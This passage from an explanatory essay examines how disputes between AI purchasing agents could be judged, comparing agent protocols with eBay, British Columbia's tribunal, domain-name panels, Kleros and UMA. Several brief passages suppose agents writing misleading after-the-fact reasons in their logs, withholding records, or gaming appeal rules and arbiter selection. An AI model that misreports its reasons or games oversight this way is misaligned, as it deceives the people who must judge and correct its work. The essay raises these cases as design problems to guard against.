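| Main evidence | Logs, contracts, messages, financial records and expert reports | A log made while the agent works, plus mandates and the parties' files |
| Who decides | Humans or AI models | A program, an AI panel or a human panel |
| How the arbiter is chosen | The dispute service decides the method | A random draw from a pool named in advance |
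| Status | Expired in April 2026 | Active until March 2027 |

Kotecha focuses on protecting evidence after a complaint. Each piece needs a hash, a timestamp and the signature of whoever submits it. Each entry in the case log also contains a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry would break the chain. But the log begins with the complaint, and if the seller edits its own records before submitting them, the chain will preserve the edited version.

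Stone starts earlier, with a chained log of the agent's actions during the job, which makes later editing easier to detect. Stone also stresses that such a log can prove what an agent did but not that the agent did what the principal wanted. ADRP therefore divides disputes into two classes.

A program decides disputes in the "cryptographic" class by checking whether anyone has altered the log, whether the agent's authorisation had expired, and whether the agent went outside its mandate. ADRP forbids sending these cases to an arbiter. Arbiters decide the "semantic" class, which includes disputes over poor quality, vague specifications, and work that meets the specification but is no use to the buyer. So a program would handle the $25 limit, if the limit was in the mandate, and arbiters would handle the missing comments.

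ADRP lets buyers attach tests to an order, such as a check that every row has a date. A program could rerun these tests, but ADRP puts work that fails them in the arbiters' class. The draft also needs updating because it places the tests in a "Cart Mandate", a document that AP2's current version has replaced with the Checkout Mandate.

The arbiter depends on the tier:

- In the lowest tier, deals settle at once and nobody can dispute them.
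- In the middle tier, for deals of up to $1,000, the buyer has 72 hours to complain and a panel of AI arbiters has four hours to rule.
- In the top tier, the buyer has 14 days to complain and a human panel has 24 hours to rule. Deals above $1,000 move up from the middle tier automatically.

The filing fee is 10% of the price, with a minimum of $1 in the middle tier and $50 in the top one. A winner gets it back. For the dataset, the fee would be $4. If a losing buyer forfeited all of it and had no other costs, a complaint would be worth filing if the chance of winning were above about 9%, compared with 30% under the $10 bond and $5 costs in the earlier example. But at that fee, AI arbiters would decide whether the dataset was "usable". Moving the case to the human tier would raise the fee to $50, more than the dataset cost.

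ADRP fixes the pool of arbiters before any dispute arises. The principal signs an "Arbitration Mandate" when it deploys the agent, naming the pool, the governing law and the fees. After a complaint, a verifiable random draw picks the panel from the pool, so neither side can choose a sympathetic one. The principal can sign a new mandate later, but it does not affect deals already under way. One weakness is that SwarmSync, Stone's company, compiles the pool.

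If the panel misses its deadline, the draft's table of tiers gives the buyer a refund, but a later passage recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing another panel. Stone's sound reason for the second rule is that a dishonest buyer could win under the first by keeping the arbiters offline.

### When the instructions are vague

A complete record can still leave the main question open. In an example Stone uses to illustrate ADRP, a business tells its agent to book a $250 hotel in Portland, meaning Oregon, but the agent books one in Portland, Maine. The panel has the original mandate, which doesn't name a state, and a log of the agent's reasoning. It finds that the agent's choice was reasonable, but that the business wanted Oregon. It returns $175 to the business and gives $75 to the hotel's side.

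That split is hard to justify from the evidence described. Nothing suggests that the hotel misstated its location, and the business gave the vague instruction, yet the hotel's side bears 70% of the loss. Another panel could reasonably have made the business pay in full. Better records would not have settled this, because the disagreement is over who should pay for an ambiguity that everyone can see. ADRP would require later panels to follow or distinguish such rulings. That might make results more predictable, but it would also spread the effects of a poor early ruling.

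If the order had included a test for the state, the agent could have caught the error before paying. Stone does not settle whether buyers will write enough good tests, and calls for a 90-day trial before any full launch.

### Can a judge trust the agents' logs?

A hash shows that nobody has changed a log since the hash was computed, but the log may have been false or incomplete from the start. An agent could record "removed unusable column" without mentioning that it never checked how many entries were blank.

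Separate logs can also be accurate without showing whether an approval applied to the final terms. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes a case where a compliance service checks an early offer and the buyer later accepts revised terms. The logs contain both events, but no evidence that the check covered the revised terms. In the dataset deal, the consultancy's log might show that it approved "all columns kept", while the seller's log shows that the agents agreed on "all usable columns kept". A judge would need to know whether the consultancy gave its approval before or after the word "usable" appeared.

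It helps a judge if both sides have signed the same record. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online purchases by agents, the buyer's platform signs the entire checkout, including the seller's signature, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. Neither side can then produce a different signed version without the other's key. This works for what the two sides exchange, but not for records that only one of them holds.

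*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* includes a simulated sale in which those private records mattered. A buyer's agent wanted eight tents, and the seller's agent claimed that only two were left. The buyer's agent found a public shipping schedule that listed a carton of the same tents leaving the warehouse, and asked how many were in stock. The seller's agent refused to disclose internal figures, and the buyer's agent gave up on the purchase, although all eight tents were available. A judge with only the messages would have good reason to suspect the seller, but would need the stock records to be sure. Kotecha's draft allows a panel to request more evidence, but that won't help if the seller has deleted it. The parties could agree beforehand that a judge may hold missing records against whoever should have kept them.

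### Can a judge trust an agent's explanation?

Suppose the judge asks the seller's agent why it removed the comments, and it replies that half the entries were blank. This may be true, but the agent wrote this explanation afterwards, possibly with only the log to work from. If so, another copy of the same AI model could give the same answer from the log without having done the job, so the explanation adds little to the log.

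Reasoning that the agent wrote down while working is better evidence, because it predates the dispute. A chained log can show that the agent wrote the text on Wednesday, before anyone complained, but not that the text includes everything that influenced the decision. The agent might have written about blank entries when it was really following its owner's instruction to keep files small.

A judge could test the explanation by having the seller give the same agent the same job again, but with the blank comments filled in. If the agent still removed the column in most of, say, twenty attempts, the blanks probably weren't the reason. One attempt wouldn't be enough, because an AI model can act differently on identical inputs. The seller would need to have kept the exact model version, instructions and data, and the judge would need some assurance that the seller had not changed them.

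Many disputes would not need this effort. The meaning of "all usable columns kept" depends mainly on what the agents wrote to each other and what a reasonable buyer would have understood, so the seller's private reason for removing the comments may not affect the result. That reason would matter more if the consultancy accused the seller of removing data to sell it separately.

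## What has online dispute resolution between people taught?

Even with a perfect record of the dataset deal, a judge would need a procedure that costs less than the $40 at stake. Online marketplaces faced this problem in the late 1990s, when strangers began selling one another cheap goods by post. Marketplaces, banks, the body that coordinates internet domain names and the government of British Columbia have since built systems for such disputes. Most follow roughly the same sequence: software collects an account of what went wrong (diagnosis), the two sides try to agree (negotiation), a neutral person may help them (mediation), and somebody rules on whatever is left (decision).

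### eBay's 60 million disputes

Colin Rule ran dispute resolution at eBay and its payment company, PayPal, from 2003 to 2011. *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017) describes how it worked. A buyer whose parcel was late chose a reason from a form. The software might show the buyer that parcels from that seller's area usually took seven days, which prevented some disputes. If the buyer went ahead, the software wrote the opening message from the buyer's answers, because an angry first message usually led to an angry exchange. The seller could reply freely. Either side could stop negotiating at any time and ask eBay or PayPal to decide.

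The average eBay dispute involved about $100. The company charged nothing for ordinary complaints, since few people would pay $30 to pursue a $50 claim. It covered the cost because it expected to save on customer service and keep people buying.

Writers on the subject often repeat that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year and that software resolves 90% of them. Both numbers go back at least to November 2010, when they appeared on a slide in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010), which defined neither. Rule's 2017 article repeats the 60 million figure, citing a 2015 BBC News story. Later appearances of the figure don't seem to be new counts.

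Most cases ended amicably, according to the same slide, so the 90%, or 54 million cases, probably includes many that the buyer and seller settled through the online forms. Software didn't weigh the evidence and pick a winner in all of them. The 90% may also include sellers' reports that a buyer had never paid. eBay's software handled these alone and gave the buyer a strike, and too many strikes led to suspension. A buyer could appeal, but the software granted every first appeal automatically, without telling buyers that it did so. Since 98% of appeals were first appeals, millions of cases produced only a few thousand human reviews a year.

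Tsurel, Doron and colleagues (2020), researchers at eBay and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, write in *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* that people resolve most disputes, which seems to contradict Rule's 90%. The claims probably differ because Rule counted every complaint, while Tsurel and colleagues meant only those that the two sides could not settle. Even on Rule's figures, 6 million cases a year would have needed a person.

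Software could decide a case if tracking showed that a parcel had stopped moving before it reached the buyer. eBay confirmed in 2015 that algorithms ruled on some of these cases, following the same steps as its staff, according to ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015). Disputes over wording were harder for software to decide. In one case that Tsurel and colleagues reproduce, a buyer complained that a bag advertised as "large" was too small. A human arbitrator read the messages and the listing and ruled for the seller because the listing gave exact measurements. The dispute over "usable" columns in the $40 dataset is similar, but there were no measurements to settle it.

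### Why most cases end early

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which ruled against Air Canada, publishes more detail about how its cases end. It handles small claims of up to C$5,000, along with disputes over condominiums, vehicle accidents and some other matters. Its free online tool asks people about their problem and offers legal information and template letters. According to the tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025), people used the tool 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and only a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal suggests that many people who didn't file a claim solved the problem themselves. Some may have given up instead, but nobody can check because the tool is anonymous.

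People who do file a claim can negotiate online, and then a case manager tries to help them agree. The tribunal closed 6,928 disputes that year:

| How the dispute ended | Share |
|---|---|
| The parties agreed, or the applicant withdrew | 54% |
| A tribunal member made a final decision | 23% |
| One side did not respond or broke the rules | 16% |
| The tribunal declined to handle it | 7% |

Tribunal members also rule on cases in which the other side never responds, usually by assuming that side is liable. A human adjudicator therefore decided about 39% of disputes, and human case managers worked on many of the rest. eBay automated far more of its disputes, 90%, though its total includes complaints that would never have reached a tribunal.

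A high share of early endings can be a good sign or a bad one, because some applicants withdraw after settling and others because they are tired of waiting. The average case at the Civil Resolution Tribunal took 277 days, up from 150 two years earlier. New disputes had grown by 66% in three years, and the budget had not kept up. In one month of 2026, the tribunal received 635 small claims and closed 548, which left 6,735 open. At that rate, clearing the open claims would take about a year even if no new ones arrived.

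Users' fees covered only about 4% of the tribunal's spending, which came to C$2,109 per closed dispute. That may be a reasonable public expense for a C$5,000 claim, but it is dozens of times the price of the dataset.

Speed seems to matter to users as well as for controlling costs. *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (Rule, 2013) compared eBay buyers' spending in the three months before a chosen month with their spending in the three months after it. Buyers who filed no dispute that month spent 108% of their earlier total. Those who filed one spent 114%, and those who reached an agreement with the seller spent 117%. Even buyers who lost their disputes increased their spending by more than those who filed none. Only buyers whose cases took more than six weeks spent less than before.

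Rule concluded that people would rather lose quickly than wait. But buyers weren't randomly assigned to have disputes. Someone whose spending is already rising makes more purchases that can go wrong, so the dispute may not have caused the increase in spending. Tsurel and colleagues later found that losing a dispute reduced how many transactions a user went on to make. This is closer to what one would expect, and it makes Rule's claim about losers hard to rely on.

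### Banks, panels and volunteer juries

A buyer who paid by card can skip the marketplace and ask the bank that issued the card for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The seller then has to show that it delivered what it promised. If the buyer's and seller's banks still disagree, the card network can decide. The buyer normally pays nothing, while the seller usually pays a fee. In Rule's data, buyers spent more after a dispute if they had used eBay's procedure, but not if they had gone to their card issuer. This gives marketplaces a reason to handle complaints themselves.

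Domain-name disputes have no compulsory negotiation or mediation and go more or less straight to a decision. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, adopted the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) in 1999 for trademark owners who say that somebody has registered their brand as a web address. The owner has to prove three things:

- The name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
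- The person who registered it has no right to it or legitimate interest in it.
- That person registered and used it in bad faith.

A panel of one or three private experts decides each case, almost always on written submissions. The busiest provider of panels is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Its standard fee is $1,500 for a single panelist, and a case takes about two months. WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* reports that other providers issued about 44% of that year's UDRP decisions. Humans make every decision, which is affordable because a brand's web address is usually worth much more than the fee.

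In 2012 Taobao, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, began sending some disputes to juries of volunteers from among its users. The juries had 31 members at first and later 13. Jurors read what the buyer and seller upload, then vote online, and the majority decides. They are unpaid, unlike the voters in the blockchain courts that came later. This makes rulings very cheap but gives jurors little reason to spend half an hour comparing two versions of a file.

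### What makes a ruling take effect

A ruling is only useful if the loser complies or somebody can act without the loser's consent. The systems differ more in this respect than in how they reach a decision:

| System | Who decides | What enforces the result |
|---|---|---|
| eBay and PayPal | Software or staff | Control of the payment and of users' accounts |
| Card chargebacks | Banks, then the card network | Control of the payment |
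| UDRP | One or three private experts | The registrar, which manages the registration, transfers or cancels the name |
| Taobao | Volunteer users | Control of the payment, held until the buyer confirms receipt |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | A tribunal member | The courts, if the winner asks them |
| EU platform (closed) | An outside body, if the trader agreed to one | Nothing on the platform itself |

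The tribunal does not collect money for winners, and some of them complain about this in its surveys. Enforcement can be slow even in domain name disputes, where registrars control the names. Georgia Tech's *Comments on the Initial Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025) reports that registrars took four months to hand over almost 3,000 names after the trademark owners had won, and that attackers were using the names in the meantime.

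The European Union's platform shows what happens when a system has no power over sellers. Consumers could use the website to submit a complaint about an online purchase and propose an approved dispute body to handle it. From January 2016, European sellers had to link to the site, a step that Rule welcomed, according to EcommerceBytes. But most sellers did not have to take part, and if a seller ignored the complaint for 30 days, the case closed.

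The EU's online dispute resolution platform attracted two to three million visits a year. Traders agreed to take part in only about 2% of complaints, so roughly 200 cases a year reached a dispute body across the whole EU. These figures imply only about 10,000 complaints a year, so most visitors never filed one. Nearly all of those who did got no further, because the trader could decline to take part. The platform closed in July 2025, officially because it was used too little to justify its cost.

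An escrow for agents avoids this problem because the seller cannot get the $40 by ignoring the dispute. It works less well once the payment has gone through, when the buyer again depends on the seller's cooperation, a bond or a court.

### Who has the advantage?

Large sellers appear in many disputes, while most buyers appear in few. Such repeat players learn which evidence works and can spread the cost of preparing it over hundreds of cases. Rule thinks this gave sellers on eBay a systematic advantage that a fair design has to offset.

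The outcomes of eBay disputes don't show whether eBay ruled neutrally. Tsurel and colleagues examined 72,023 disputes from 2010 to 2019 in which an arbitrator had clearly ruled for one side, and sellers won 59.6% of them. On average, the sellers had made eleven times as many transactions as the buyers. But the sample left out settlements and cases that ended because one side did not respond. Sellers with weak cases may often have refunded the buyer or stayed silent, in which case the remaining disputes would favour sellers even under a neutral arbitrator. EcommerceBytes reported in 2015 that some sellers thought eBay sided with buyers over damaged parcels.

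Having more cases can even be a weakness if reputation is at stake. Rule describes car buyers who admitted that the car was as advertised but threatened to leave a bad review unless the seller gave them something extra. Most dealers gave in. A dealer might sell only ten cars a month, so one bad review stayed prominent for a long time and could cost more than $1,000 in lost sales.

Tsurel and colleagues use a buyer's false claim on eBay to show why simple rules fail. The buyer said that a $142.99 phone had arrived as an empty box, and sent photographs. The seller had been on the site for twelve years but had also been in more than 2,000 disputes, so neither side's story was obviously more believable. The arbitrator found that the buyer had eight open cases about empty boxes, all for similar items, and ruled against the buyer. The case may be better evidence for the value of access to records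 than for the value of human judgement, because a program could also have counted the buyer's open cases if it had been written to check them.

### Choosing the court

Trademark owners may have an advantage under the UDRP because they choose which provider hears the case, and providers depend on them for business. GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) counted 3,015 domain names in decisions from the second quarter of 2025, and panels transferred 94.2% of them to the complainant. Critics have long argued that the procedure itself favours complainants, as *Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference* (2024) notes.

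In *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract data from 90,153 disputes and looked for forum shopping, which means choosing a court or dispute provider because it is likely to agree with you. They focused on lawyers, who file many cases and have a clear incentive to win. In almost a third of the disputes, the choice of provider fitted a pattern of forum shopping. The researchers also found four busy panelists who had both represented a trademark owner as a lawyer and judged that owner's disputes, typically within about three years. This affected only a few dozen disputes.

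Panels have also decided most domain disputes without a response from the registrant, according to *The Cost of Silence* by Adjibi, Kleiman and colleagues. A registrant who doesn't respond may still have a case. Georgia Tech reports that such registrants won between 2% and 8% of disputes before a single panelist, depending on the provider, and between 20% and 50% before panels of three. The larger panel may not be the cause of that difference, because the cases that go to three panelists may be unusual.

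Defenders of the UDRP reply that complainants win because they file strong cases. The DNS Research Federation points out that filing takes money and effort, which discourages people with weak claims. WIPO-ICA (2025), a joint review by WIPO and an association of domain-name investors, says that most disputes involve obvious abuse that the registrant doesn't try to defend. It adds that WIPO panels have dismissed about 7,000 cases and, in about 500 of them, criticised the complainant for abusing the process.

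This is a good answer to the 94% figure, because a neutral panel that received only strong cases would also side with complainants nearly every time. It is a weaker answer to the forum-shopping evidence, because although a lawyer might prefer a provider for its fees or speed, the trademark owner would still be the only side with a choice. Rule's team avoided giving one side that choice when it designed a review service for the car dealers' complaints about unfair ratings. Complainants paid $130, and eBay assigned each case in rotation to one of three outside providers.

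### Short reasons and few appeals

Cheap rulings often come with little explanation. In Tsurel and colleagues' data, eBay arbitrators' summaries averaged roughly 600 to 900 characters, or about 100 to 150 words. Rule defends using detailed guidelines instead of long reasons and precedents. If every reviewer applies the same specific criteria, users get consistent results without anyone searching through old cases. This approach probably works better for late parcels than for disputes nobody anticipated when writing the guidelines.

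Short procedures can also miss facts. The Civil Resolution Tribunal normally decides on written evidence. In one case it ordered a condominium owner to undo alterations that the owner said the council president had approved. British Columbia's Supreme Court set the ruling aside in 2024. It held that the tribunal should have properly considered whether such a contested point needed a fuller procedure, perhaps an oral hearing, even though neither side had asked for one.

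More levels of appeal do not always make the meaning of words clearer. Another case from the tribunal turned on whether an inflatable hot tub on a balcony counted as "patio furniture" under a building's bylaws. The tribunal decided in 2022 that it did, partly because people could move it. The Supreme Court left that decision in place, but the Court of Appeal reversed it in 2024. A right of appeal would likewise not necessarily make the answer about usable columns more predictable.

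People appeal much more often when it is easy:

| System | How many rulings people challenged |
|---|---|
| Nominet, which runs .uk domain names | 4 of 237 decisions in 2024 |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | 33 court applications in a year with 1,598 final decisions |
| eBay | About 20% of sampled rulings |

The UDRP has no internal appeal. A loser can go to a national court, but this is expensive, and some countries' laws may not allow it. The WIPO-ICA review reports that its experts unanimously supported adding an appeal stage in principle but could not agree on the details. It cites Nominet's low number of appeals as a success, on the theory that panels take more care if someone might overrule them. The cost of appealing could explain the low number just as well. On eBay, where appealing took little effort, a second arbitrator often reversed the first, sometimes after seeing new information.

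### What carries over to agents

The easiest lesson to apply is to prevent disputes. eBay received many complaints about who should pay to return an item, so it changed the selling form to ask for the return terms and showed them more prominently to buyers. Complaints about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter. Requiring sellers to list the columns they removed would work the same way. An agent could fill in the list with less effort than a person, and buyers' agents would be less likely than human buyers to skip it.

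Fixed complaint forms should carry over too, because they turn a vague grievance into something a program can sort. Assigning arbiters in rotation or at random may matter even more for agents than for people. Lawyers can notice which domain-name provider favours their clients, but a company running a million purchasing agents could compare every arbiter's rulings by product, price and wording. Random assignment within a pool, as in Stone's draft protocol, would prevent agents from using those comparisons to pick an arbiter, though they could still tailor each complaint to the one they get.

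Other features worked because complaining is tiresome for people. Three-quarters of the uses of British Columbia's online tool never became claims, but an agent could file every one of them with almost no effort. If all 35,146 uses had become claims and the same 23% had needed a final decision, the tribunal's members would have had to write about 8,000 decisions instead of 1,598. The real share would probably be lower, since some of those people had no valid claim or had already solved the problem. But an agent that lost nothing by filing could pursue those claims anyway.

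Agents would also answer more complaints than people do. This could make results fairer, particularly for domain owners who now lose without responding, and it would turn many easy default rulings into contested cases. But agents might also settle more often, because another round of bargaining takes them little effort and their negotiations don't start with an angry message. Experience with disputes between people offers little guidance on which effect would be larger.

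eBay's automatic first appeal would fail quickly. It depended on buyers not knowing about it and on most of them receiving only one strike. A developer could discover the rule by having a few agents appeal, and then program all the others to do the same. If new accounts were cheap, each one would come with a free pardon. Any hidden leniency in a system for agents would probably become public knowledge in the same way.

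Long, polished submissions would be weaker evidence of a strong case, since an agent can write one for any claim. Domain-name panels already receive AI-written arguments. In a 2025 case that WIPO lists among the year's most notable, the panel warned that such responses need thorough checking, especially when no evidence supports them.

Charging the loser would discourage empty claims and automatic appeals. The WIPO-ICA review rejected this for domain names, partly because the winner would have trouble collecting the money unless both sides had paid into an escrow or posted a bond. Agents' deals can include both escrow and bonds from the start. But charging the loser, like requiring a bond from the buyer, can also deter good claims over small sums.

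## What happened when smart contracts sent disputes to paid human voters?

A smart contract can hold the $40 for the dataset and release it on command, but no program can work out whether the missing comments were "usable". Taobao gave questions like that to unpaid volunteers, while several blockchain projects have paid strangers to answer them since 2018. The voters put up their own money, and those in the minority lose some of it to those in the majority.

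Kleros and UMA are the two systems with substantial records. Kleros's developers designed it as a court for disputes such as those between buyers and sellers. UMA (Universal Market Access) supplies answers to other blockchain programs, and its voters settle disputed bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on the outcomes of elections, wars and sports.

### How a Kleros jury works

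Lesaege, George and Ast (2020), in *Kleros*, describe the system they helped to design. If the two agents had named Kleros in the contract that holds the $40, their dispute could proceed as follows:

1. People who want to be jurors stake PNK, Kleros's own token, in a court for a particular subject, such as software development. Staking means locking up tokens that the holder may lose.
2. The buyer and the seller each deposit enough money to pay the jury. If only one of them pays, that side wins without a hearing.
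3. A program draws three jurors at random from the people who have staked in that court.
4. The jurors read the evidence and vote in secret. Each submits a hash of the vote mixed with a random number, and reveals the vote after voting closes.
5. The option with the most votes wins, and the smart contract moves the $40. The winning side gets its deposit back, and the losing side's deposit pays the jurors.
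6. The loser can appeal to a larger jury.

Jurors who voted for the winning option share the fees, plus the tokens that the other jurors lose.

A juror's chance of selection depends on how much they stake. Someone with 20% of the tokens staked in a court will fill 20% of its seats on average, and may get two votes on the same jury. Weighting the draw by stake makes it expensive to fill a jury with duplicate accounts, but gives richer jurors more votes. Jurors don't have to prove their identity or expertise, according to *Decentralized justice* (2023), a review by researchers at Kleros and two universities.

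The contract lists the options jurors can choose from. Unlike a contract under *ERC-8183*, it could include a partial refund, such as $10. But more options can split the vote. Suppose four of seven jurors want a partial refund, but two of them prefer $10 and two prefer $15. The full refund then wins with three votes. Lesaege and colleagues acknowledged this problem and planned to let jurors rank the options.

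Each appeal goes to one more than twice the previous number of jurors, so the juries grow from 3 to 7, 15 and 31. If each juror costs $3, the first jury costs $9, the first appeal $21 and the second $45, which is more than the price of the dataset. Outsiders can pay for an appeal in return for money that the other side has staked on it. But Lesaege and colleagues point out that the funders on both sides, taken together, lose money, because the jurors' fees come out of their deposits. Outsiders will therefore pay only if they think one side has a good chance of winning, and a dispute over the word "usable" may not attract any funders.

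### Do jurors earn more for being right?

Suppose a juror thinks the buyer will win with probability q. A vote that matches the final ruling earns G, and a vote that doesn't costs D. The average payoffs are:

- for a vote for the buyer, qG − (1 − q)D
- for a vote for the seller, (1 − q)G − qD

Voting for the buyer pays better whenever q is above one half. Neither formula includes the juror's own opinion of the case. For example, if G is $3 and D is $6, a juror might believe that the comments were usable but think the seller has a 70% chance of winning. On average, that juror would lose $3.30 by voting for the buyer and earn 30 cents by voting for the seller.

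Lesaege and colleagues still expect jurors to vote honestly, based on an idea from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. People who can't communicate often settle on an answer that stands out, which Schelling called a focal point. In 2014, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, proposed using focal points to collect facts. Lesaege and colleagues illustrate his proposal with token holders who must say whether it rained in Paris that morning. If it did, each would expect the others to say so, and telling the truth would be the best way to match the majority.

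Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, object that many disputes have no focal point, since the parties would usually settle if the right answer were obvious. They also warn of false focal points, such as a prejudice or misconception that jurors expect one another to share. A court could then keep producing the same wrong answer, and any juror who voted against it would lose money.

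Which answer becomes a focal point depends heavily on who is choosing, as the standard example shows. According to Lesaege and colleagues, people who have to meet a stranger in New York without a plan most often choose the information booth at Grand Central Terminal, at noon. Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel think many would choose Times Square.

Their argument about settlement probably goes too far, because people also contest clear cases in the hope that the other side will give up. A seller who sent an empty file might do this, even though a jury could easily decide the case. The argument is much stronger for the missing comments, where a juror has to guess how strangers would read "usable".

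Lesaege and colleagues reply that some answers will still seem more likely than others, and that no court is always right. They think the system works as long as honest jurors gain more than they lose. That would keep jurors coming back, but it doesn't show that buyers and sellers get the right rulings.

Jurors also need a reason to read the evidence. Lesaege and colleagues compare a juror who studies the case with one who guesses, assuming that all the other jurors study it. Let M be the number of jurors, f the fee per juror, D what a juror can lose and e the value of the effort. A juror who studies the case picks the winning side with probability p, and a juror who guesses does so with probability t. Their average payoffs are:

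- for studying the case, (f + D)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D − e
- for guessing, (f + D)(t/p)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D

The table applies these formulas to a jury of three. Studying the case takes $2 of effort, and the juror who guesses flips a coin.

| Case | Studies the case | Flips a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (p = 80%), $3 fee, $6 at risk | +$0.93 | −$0.42 |
| Unclear (p = 60%), $3 fee, $6 at risk | +$0.42 | +$1.02 |
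| Unclear (p = 60%), $5 fee, $20 at risk | +$1.40 | −$0.50 |

Careful work is hardest to pay for in the cases that most need it. In the unclear case, the coin flipper earns more than the careful juror, because careful jurors often end up on the losing side and the coin flipper collects some of what they lose. The court can correct this by raising both the fee and the amount at risk, but three jurors would then cost $15, more than a third of the price of the dataset.

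### A bribe that may cost nothing

In 2015 Buterin described what is now known as the "p plus epsilon" attack on this kind of voting. The attacker promises to pay anyone who votes for the wrong answer the normal reward (p) plus a small extra amount (epsilon), but only if the wrong answer loses.

Suppose a juror earns a fixed $3 for voting with the ruling and loses $6 otherwise. The seller of the dataset offers $9.10 to each juror who votes for the seller, but pays only if the buyer wins.

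| The juror's vote | If the buyer wins | If the seller wins |
|---|---|---|
| For the buyer | +$3.00 | −$6.00 |
| For the seller, without the bribe | −$6.00 | +$3.00 |
| For the seller, with the bribe | +$3.10 | +$3.00 |

With the bribe on offer, a juror earns more by voting for the seller, whichever side wins. If all the jurors work this out and vote for the seller, the seller wins and owes them nothing. The jurors don't have to trust the seller to pay, because a smart contract can hold the bribe money.

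Kleros replies that its rewards aren't fixed. According to *Decentralized justice*, the attack needs a much larger budget when the losing jurors' tokens go to the winning jurors. Suppose all three jurors plan to take the bribe but expect the buyer to win on appeal. A juror who voted for the buyer instead would collect all three fees and the other two jurors' losses, $21 in total. To prevent this, the seller would have to promise each juror more than $27 and hold more than $81 in reserve to save a $40 sale. With fixed rewards, a reserve of $27.30 would be enough. The gap widens as juries grow. With 15 jurors, the seller would need more than $2,025, compared with about $136 under fixed rewards.

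This defence works only if somebody appeals. If the buyer can't pay $21 for a jury of seven, the bribed ruling stands and the bribe costs the briber nothing. Kleros's researchers tested several attacks on an early version of the system, including this bribe and ordinary ones. *Decentralized justice* does not establish how well the defences would work over longer periods or with different groups of jurors.

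### Kleros's caseload

By October 2023, Kleros had completed more than 1,500 disputes, or about 300 a year since 2018, according to *Decentralized justice*. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal closes 300 disputes in about two weeks. Kleros was nevertheless the busiest system of its kind, and the developers of two rivals, Aragon and Jur, had stopped maintaining them.

A court with so few cases can't support many jurors. Lesaege and colleagues explain the system with a fictional software developer in Nairobi who judges disputes on the bus and earns a couple of thousand dollars a year from it. If 300 disputes a year each had three jurors at $20 per juror, the total pay would be $18,000, enough to pay about nine people what he earns. Appeals would add some work. Jurors who rarely get a case have little reason to keep tokens locked up, and a court with few jurors is easier to take over.

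Kleros may also have been more useful for certifying crypto tokens than for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. In their Stanford case study, *Kleros*, Bergolla, Seif and Eken (2022) highlight this use, which they call a "decentralized sheriff", and argue that it fills a gap in the regulation of the crypto market. Checking a token against published criteria is more like counting the rows in a file than deciding what "usable" means.

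### How UMA settles bets on Polymarket

A Polymarket bet is usually a yes-or-no question. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Once the result seems clear, UMA's version of optimistic settlement begins:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. If nobody challenges the answer in time, Polymarket's smart contract pays the winners.
3. A challenger has to post an equal bond. After the first challenge, somebody proposes an answer again.
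4. A second challenge sends the question to a vote. Anyone who has staked UMA tokens can take part, with one vote per token. The votes are secret at first, and voting lasts two to four days.
5. An answer needs the support of 65% of the staked tokens.
6. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners, and people who don't vote also pay a penalty.

This procedure was still in use in December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported that a bet had reached the last stage after two challenges. Polymarket's newer platform for US customers doesn't use UMA.

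UMA lets the same large token holders vote on every question, instead of drawing a jury as Kleros does. The loser can't appeal to a larger jury. The secrecy of the vote is also weak, because voters argue about the answer on Discord, a chat service, and can announce how they are voting.

### When large holders decide

In March 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April, in a market with about $7 million in trading. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this market as its main example of a failed settlement. Somebody proposed "Yes" although there was no qualifying agreement, and somebody else challenged the proposal. The evidence was public and the correct response was to wait, but UMA's voters made "Yes" final. Polymarket blamed an "unprecedented" attack by a large UMA holder.

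The large holder may not have needed a majority. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2026), in *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets*, explain that other voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders openly back a wrong answer. A small voter who knew there was no deal could still have voted "Yes" to avoid the financial penalty.

UMA's voting power is highly concentrated. Rahman and colleagues found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to decide any question. Partway through a voting round in May 2026, Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* showed that 22 of 362 voters held 94.6% of the tokens committed by then. One person can own several wallets, so the true concentration may be higher.

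Control of the vote is also fairly cheap. About 19.7 million tokens were staked at the time, and a token cost 51 cents, so 65% of the stake was worth roughly $6.5 million. Buying that many tokens would push up the price, and an obvious attack would probably make it crash, leaving the attacker with a loss. UMA relies partly on that loss to deter attacks, but the loss doesn't depend on the size of the bet, so it may not be enough when the bet is very large.

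For 3,029 challenged Polymarket bets, Liu, Yang and colleagues compared what an attacker could have gained with the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. The potential gain was larger in 24 of them. That is less than 1% of the total, but these are the bets most worth attacking. If an attack succeeds, UMA penalizes the honest voters, because it treats the majority's answer as correct.

### When the wording is unclear

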